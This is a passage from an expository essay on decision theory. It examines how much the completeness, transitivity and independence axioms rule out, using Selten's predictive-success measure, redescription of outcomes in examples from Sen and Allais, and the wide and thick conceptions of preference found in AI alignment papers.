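| Transitive, with every pair strictly ranked | 6 | 24 |
| A complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed | 13 | 75 |
| Transitive, with gaps allowed | 19 | 219 |
| Only that she never prefers each of two options to the other | 27 | 729 |

With three options, transitivity excludes eight patterns of preference. Two are cycles, and in the other six a person prefers x to y and y to z but doesn't prefer x to z. Completeness excludes another six, in which a person prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and the third. Ruth's preferences had this form, since she preferred the better-paid school job to the original one but ranked neither against the orchestra.

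Dropping completeness therefore weakens the theory, but it still rules out some patterns. The share it excludes also grows with the number of options, since it permits 70% of the patterns with three options, 30% with four and about 7% with five.

These figures assume that the agent can answer "neither". If she has to pick one option from each pair, as most tests of language models require, there are only eight patterns for three options. An agent who ranked none of the options could produce any of the eight, including the two that are cyclic. So the axioms for preferences with gaps don't rule out any pattern of forced choices unless we already know some of the agent's preferences.

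### Rewarding a theory for taking risks

A weak theory is right more often, simply because it permits more. The economist Reinhard Selten, in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, studied a way to correct for this:

m = r − a,

where r is the share of the theory's predictions that are correct and a is the share of all possible outcomes that it permits. A theory that permits everything is always right, so r and a are both 1 and it scores 0. A theory can score close to 1 only by succeeding when almost anything else would have refuted it, and it scores close to −1 if it permits almost everything and still fails.

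Suppose 100 people answer questions about three options. Fifty strictly rank every pair, 80 give a complete ranking if we allow ties, and 90 satisfy transitivity if we allow gaps in the ranking.

| Theory | Share of people it fits | Share of patterns it permits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Ranking with ties | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Transitivity with gaps | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
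| Any pattern | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Allowing ties improves the score here because the theory then fits 30 more people. Allowing gaps as well lowers the score because the theory fits only 10 more people but permits six more patterns.

Beatty and Crawford applied Selten's measure to household purchases. On this measure, predicting that the shopper whose budget doubled at unchanged prices would be consistent scores zero. But the score depends on how we count the possible outcomes. The table gives all 27 patterns equal weight, although some may be much more plausible than others before anyone answers.

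In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2020) used the measure to test whether incomplete preferences are too vague to guide policy. They studied 102 students who chose between payment plans in an experiment, and ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people who lived alone. In the experiment, 53% of the students made choices that contained cycles, as did all of the shoppers in the grocery data, so no single ranking could fit those choices. One method they tested ranks x above y only if the person sometimes chose x when y was available and never chose y when x was available.

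The resulting rankings had gaps but were surprisingly precise. For people with inconsistent choices, they left an average of 1.32 options per menu in the experiment and 1.31 in the grocery data. The average scores were 0.46 and 0.95, out of possible maximums of 0.58 and 0.96. Part of this success was guaranteed, because the method can't rank y above x if someone chose x when y was available. It therefore never excludes a choice used to construct the ranking, and the scores measure only how few options the rankings left. However, Bouacida and Martin also report high scores for choices they had not used to construct the rankings.

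The position of a gap in someone's preferences can affect our predictions more than the number of gaps. Bouacida and Martin imagine two consumers whose rankings satisfy the same axioms and each have one gap, between B₁ and B₂. The first consumer prefers A to both, so we can predict that she will choose A from all three. The second prefers both to A, so we can predict only that she won't choose A.

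### A utility function for any behaviour

So far we have fixed the options before looking at what the agent does. Without this restriction, we can make any behaviour consistent. Take everything an agent did, call it h, and define

u(h) = 1, and u(x) = 0 for every other course of action x.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A reasonable explanation is that she values an apple more than an orange, but her behaviour also maximises a utility function that gives 1 only to that exact sequence of purchases. We could describe a stone in the same way. If it rolls down a hill and stops against a tree, it maximises a function that gives 1 only to that exact movement and stopping point.

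The function is exact, and h maximises it. But we can write it only after we know h, and we could just as easily have written one for anything else the agent might have done. It also doesn't help us predict what she will buy tomorrow. The claim that some utility function of this kind fits her behaviour scores 0 on Selten's measure.

The earlier tests still have value. The shopper who contradicted herself over apples and loaves made purchases that no utility function can fit if it depends only on the contents of the baskets and increases with the amount of food. We could remove the contradiction only by treating a basket in week 1 as a different option from the same basket in week 2. The triviality argument distinguishes every option in this way, since an agent never repeats her whole history.

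Opposite preferences can also produce the same behaviour. An agent who always maximises u behaves exactly like one who always minimises −u. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones of this kind. They suggest assuming instead that people make reasonable use of limited time and memory. A utility function that nobody could compute is then a poor explanation of what someone did, even if it fits perfectly. This assumption makes the theory stronger, but it is a claim about the agent's mind rather than about consistency.

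### The last apple

It is sometimes sensible to change how an option is described. In another of Amartya Sen's examples, a dinner guest finds one apple in the bowl and politely takes nothing. She would have taken an apple if there had been two.

Call the apples y and z. She takes y when her options are y, z or nothing, but takes nothing when her options are only y or nothing. This breaks a basic principle of consistent choice, that someone who picks an option from a large menu should also pick it from a smaller menu that contains it. No ranking of y, z and nothing fits both choices. Yet she seems reasonable, and we can explain her behaviour by distinguishing between taking the last apple and taking an apple that leaves one for somebody else. She prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple, but would rather take an apple than nothing if another is left.

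Baccelli and Mongin (2021) discuss a similar example about cake in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* and object that this kind of rescue is logically trivial. Once we redescribe the options, the smaller menu contains "taking the last apple", which is not on the larger menu, so the principle about larger and smaller menus no longer applies. The guest satisfies it only in the sense that someone without a car satisfies every speed limit. Baccelli and Mongin would prefer a description under which the principle and her first choice together imply her second.

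They also consider a more formal treatment, in which a rule of politeness specifies which options on each menu are forbidden and the principle applies only to the permitted ones. This places the example within a general theory of choice, but the principle again does not apply, because the last apple is forbidden.

The objection is correct about the principle, but the redescription may still rule out a lot of behaviour. Suppose the guest visits ten houses, whose bowls contain from one to ten identical apples. At each house she takes either one apple or nothing, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible patterns of behaviour. If she has a fixed strict preference between the options as we describe them, the number of these patterns she could show depends on the description.

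| Description of taking an apple | Patterns allowed |
|---|---|
| Taking an apple | 2 |
| Taking the last apple, or taking one and leaving others | 4 |
| Taking an apple from a bowl of exactly this size | 1,024 |

The first description excludes polite behaviour. The second allows it but still excludes 1,020 patterns of choice, such as taking an apple only from bowls that contain four or seven apples. Only the third makes the theory empty. One extra distinction therefore weakens the theory very little, provided we apply it consistently to every bowl.

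An agent can also learn something from a larger menu. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. Her tastes and manners don't have to change, because she learns from the offer of cocaine what kind of house she would be visiting, and the invitation to tea is no longer what she thought it was. Baccelli and Mongin describe a theory that treats the original invitation as an uncertain option, which might lead to tea in either kind of house. The theory covers many such cases, but it too avoids the violation without predicting the refusal.

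### Which differences count?

If some distinctions are harmless and others make the theory empty, we need a rule for deciding which to allow. The philosopher John Broome proposed that we count two outcomes as different when the difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and as the same otherwise. Consideration for other guests is a good reason to leave the last apple, so we may distinguish it from the others. A guest who took apples only from bowls with an even number of them would be inconsistent, unless she had a good reason to care about even numbers.

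Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" can mean either that the agent's preferences only fit together or that they are justified. On the first reading, Broome's rule excludes nothing, because we can give the second guest a preference for even numbers, and her choices then fit together as well as anyone's. On the second, the rule excludes a good deal, but we can't find out whether someone is consistent until we have decided what is worth caring about. An economist who adopted the axioms to avoid such questions would have to answer them, and might even have to ask whether table manners are justified before applying the theory to the polite guest.

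The philosopher James Dreier raises a different difficulty, which is that an observer may justify a choice with a good reason that was not the agent's own. If the guest ignored the single apple because she was distracted, we could still make her choices consistent by crediting her with good manners. But she would not have had the preference we attributed to her, so her choices might really be inconsistent.

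Dreier's objection suggests a different rule, under which we distinguish two outcomes only if the agent prefers one to the other. To apply it, we need evidence of her preferences other than the choices we are trying to explain. For example, we could ask the guest whether she minds taking the last apple. With animals, researchers have to get this evidence from experiments, as they did when they separately measured how hunger affects starlings.

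Asking is less useful when the difference is hard to describe. In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a problem that we can set up with 100 numbered balls. One ball is drawn, and its number decides the prize, in millions of old French francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

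Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B, because A is certain to make you rich, and D over C, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and D's prize is much larger. But A and B pay the same if the ball is numbered from 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we ignore those balls, the two choices are identical. A close relative of the independence axiom in Savage's theory therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

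A defender of the axiom can redescribe the prizes. If ball 11 comes up, someone who chose B gets nothing and regrets giving up a certain fortune, whereas someone who chose D gets nothing but would probably have got nothing anyway. These are different outcomes, so the two choices are no longer identical and the axiom doesn't connect them.

Baccelli and Mongin test this defence by asking what the regret is. In the standard theories, regret depends on the difference between what you got and what the other option would have paid on the same ball. For ball 11, those payoffs are 0 and 100 in both cases, so someone who chose D should feel as much regret as someone who chose B. Regret in this sense can't explain Allais's choices.

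Disappointment is a better explanation. It depends on how the prize you get compares with what your own option might have paid. B pays 139 on average and D pays 50, so getting nothing from B is more disappointing than getting nothing from D. A theory of disappointment can therefore explain why someone would choose A and D. However, it makes the value of a prize on one ball depend on the prizes on the others, which the axiom was meant to exclude. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that in this case a worked-out theory can explain the choices or keep the axiom, but not both.

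In a comment on their paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz prefers to keep the simple rule of expected utility and constrain the utility function instead. For example, we might describe the outcome as "nothing, after an average of 139", and require its utility to fall as the average rises. Expected utility would then exclude very little by itself, because we could describe every prize in this way. Most of the exclusions would come from the constraint, which we could test by changing the average and watching what people choose.

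### Any process that brings about liking

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) give one of the widest definitions of preference in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. They are concerned that recommender systems, such as those for songs or videos, change what people like as well as what they do. To study this, they define a preference as any mental process that brings about a sense of liking or disliking something, whether conscious or unconscious, reflective or automatic. Their definition covers desires, habits, emotional reactions, intentions, goals and even beliefs about what an action will lead to.

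The definition still excludes some things. Remembering a telephone number doesn't normally make anyone like or dislike anything, so it isn't a preference. Some kinds of wanting may not be preferences either. Patients whose medicine makes them gamble compulsively, apparently without enjoying it more, feel a strong pull towards gambling, but that pull need not make them like anything. An economist would say that these patients prefer to gamble, so the definition leaves out some economic preferences even though it adds many other things.

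But the broader definition excludes no pattern of choice, because completeness and transitivity concern comparisons and a liking can be for one thing alone. Franklin and colleagues suggest that we can understand a preference in the narrower sense as a comparison between desires, each with its own intensity. If these intensities were fixed and determined choice, they would rule out cycles, but the broader definition doesn't require this. We also can't tell from the definition whether two likings conflict, which of them will prevail, or what the person will do.

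The wide definition also blurs the distinction between beliefs and preferences. Suppose a woman reads that her favourite chocolate company uses forced labour and stops liking its chocolate. In Savage's theory, she may have changed only her beliefs and still want what she always wanted, including that nobody be forced to work. On the wide definition, her new belief is also a preference, because it brings about a dislike. If a recommender system showed her the article, it would have changed her preferences by informing her. Franklin and colleagues care about the difference between legitimate influence and manipulation, but they need further ideas to distinguish them, such as people's preferences about how their own preferences should change.

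Their definition is part of a framework with four factors: preference, behaviour, capability (a person's skills and knowledge) and choice architecture (the surroundings in which people act). The framework includes nine of the twelve possible direct influences of one factor on another. It leaves out only the influences of preference on capability, preference on choice architecture, and capability on choice architecture. Most of the nine have no stated size or direction, so it would be hard to find an observation that contradicted the framework as a whole.

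One part, the claim that people on average prefer activities they find easier, is more definite and could be false. Some language models appear to be counterexamples to a similar claim about machines, since they favour difficult tasks. The wide definition may still be useful as a list of what to measure. A company that recorded only clicks would miss a change in its users' habits or emotions, even with plenty of data on their choices.

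### Leaving the word alone

Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton also worked on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which takes nearly the opposite approach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "preference" only for an ordering of options, and use other concepts to explain what produces that ordering. They call preference a thin concept because it conveys only that one thing is better than another. Thick concepts, such as beauty, humour and health, also describe what is good about a thing.

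They propose that we model a decision in three stages:

1. Evaluate: the agent judges the options separately by each value that matters to her.
2. Commensurate: she weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can, which gives her a preference ranking, possibly with gaps.
3. Decide: she chooses an action on the basis of that ranking.

Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she may fall into poverty, and moving to a country that offers security without political freedom. She can judge both countries by freedom and by security but may be unable to weigh freedom against security. Her preferences then have a gap, and the first stage explains why.

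The proposal distinguishes beliefs, values and preferences, but it is a framework rather than a theory. If we can choose the values and how to weigh them after seeing the decision, we can explain any decision. For example, we could assume that an agent has two strict rankings and prefers one option to another only when both rank it higher. Two such rankings can produce all 19 transitive patterns of preference over three options, including those with gaps, and all 219 over four options, so in these cases the assumption rules out nothing that transitivity allows.

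A broadened concept of preference rules out more when it specifies what the agent values. Suppose that, by every standard Ruth uses, more pay for the same job is better. She must then prefer the better-paid school job to the original one, which leaves only 6 of the 19 patterns. This modest claim rules out as many patterns as completeness would if it required her to rank every pair strictly, but Ruth can satisfy it without comparing teaching with music.

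In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) take this idea further with what they call thick models of value. They complain that a preference ordering can't distinguish a value from an addiction or a passing fashion, and has no convenient place for reasons. A mother may care about her health so that she can be there for her children. If we know this, we can guess that she would refuse a treatment that kept her away from them for years, even if we have never seen her make such a choice. An ordering that merely put health near the top would suggest that she would accept the treatment.

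A thick model limits what can count as a value without specifying which values are right, much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence. Edelman and colleagues list several kinds of limits. For example, a model might include only things that people value for more than their usefulness, which would exclude acquiring wealth. It might require that a value come from someone's experience of a real moral situation, or that it correct an error in a value the person held before.

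Their main example is a method that Oliver Klingefjord and others developed for finding out how people think a chatbot should behave. One question was how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to in making the decision. Some who at first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion decided, on reflection, that it mattered whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The researchers combined these answers into a network called a moral graph and used it to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

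That is evidence that people accept the method, but not that it is precise. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Some of the models they cite are mathematical. In one, artificial agents infer a social norm when individual desires can't explain what a group does, then weigh the norm against their own aims. But the model does this by adding norms to a utility function, so it extends the economic theory more than it replaces it.

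The moral graph also brings back pairwise comparisons, because "wiser than" relates values just as "better than" relates options. The graph's form does not make the relation transitive. If three participants rank three values ABC, BCA and CAB, their majority judgements will form the same cycle as the hiring committee's. Edelman and colleagues leave open what formal guarantees such methods can offer. An algorithm can still pick a winner from the cycle, but the result will depend on how the researchers designed the algorithm as well as on what the participants think is wise.
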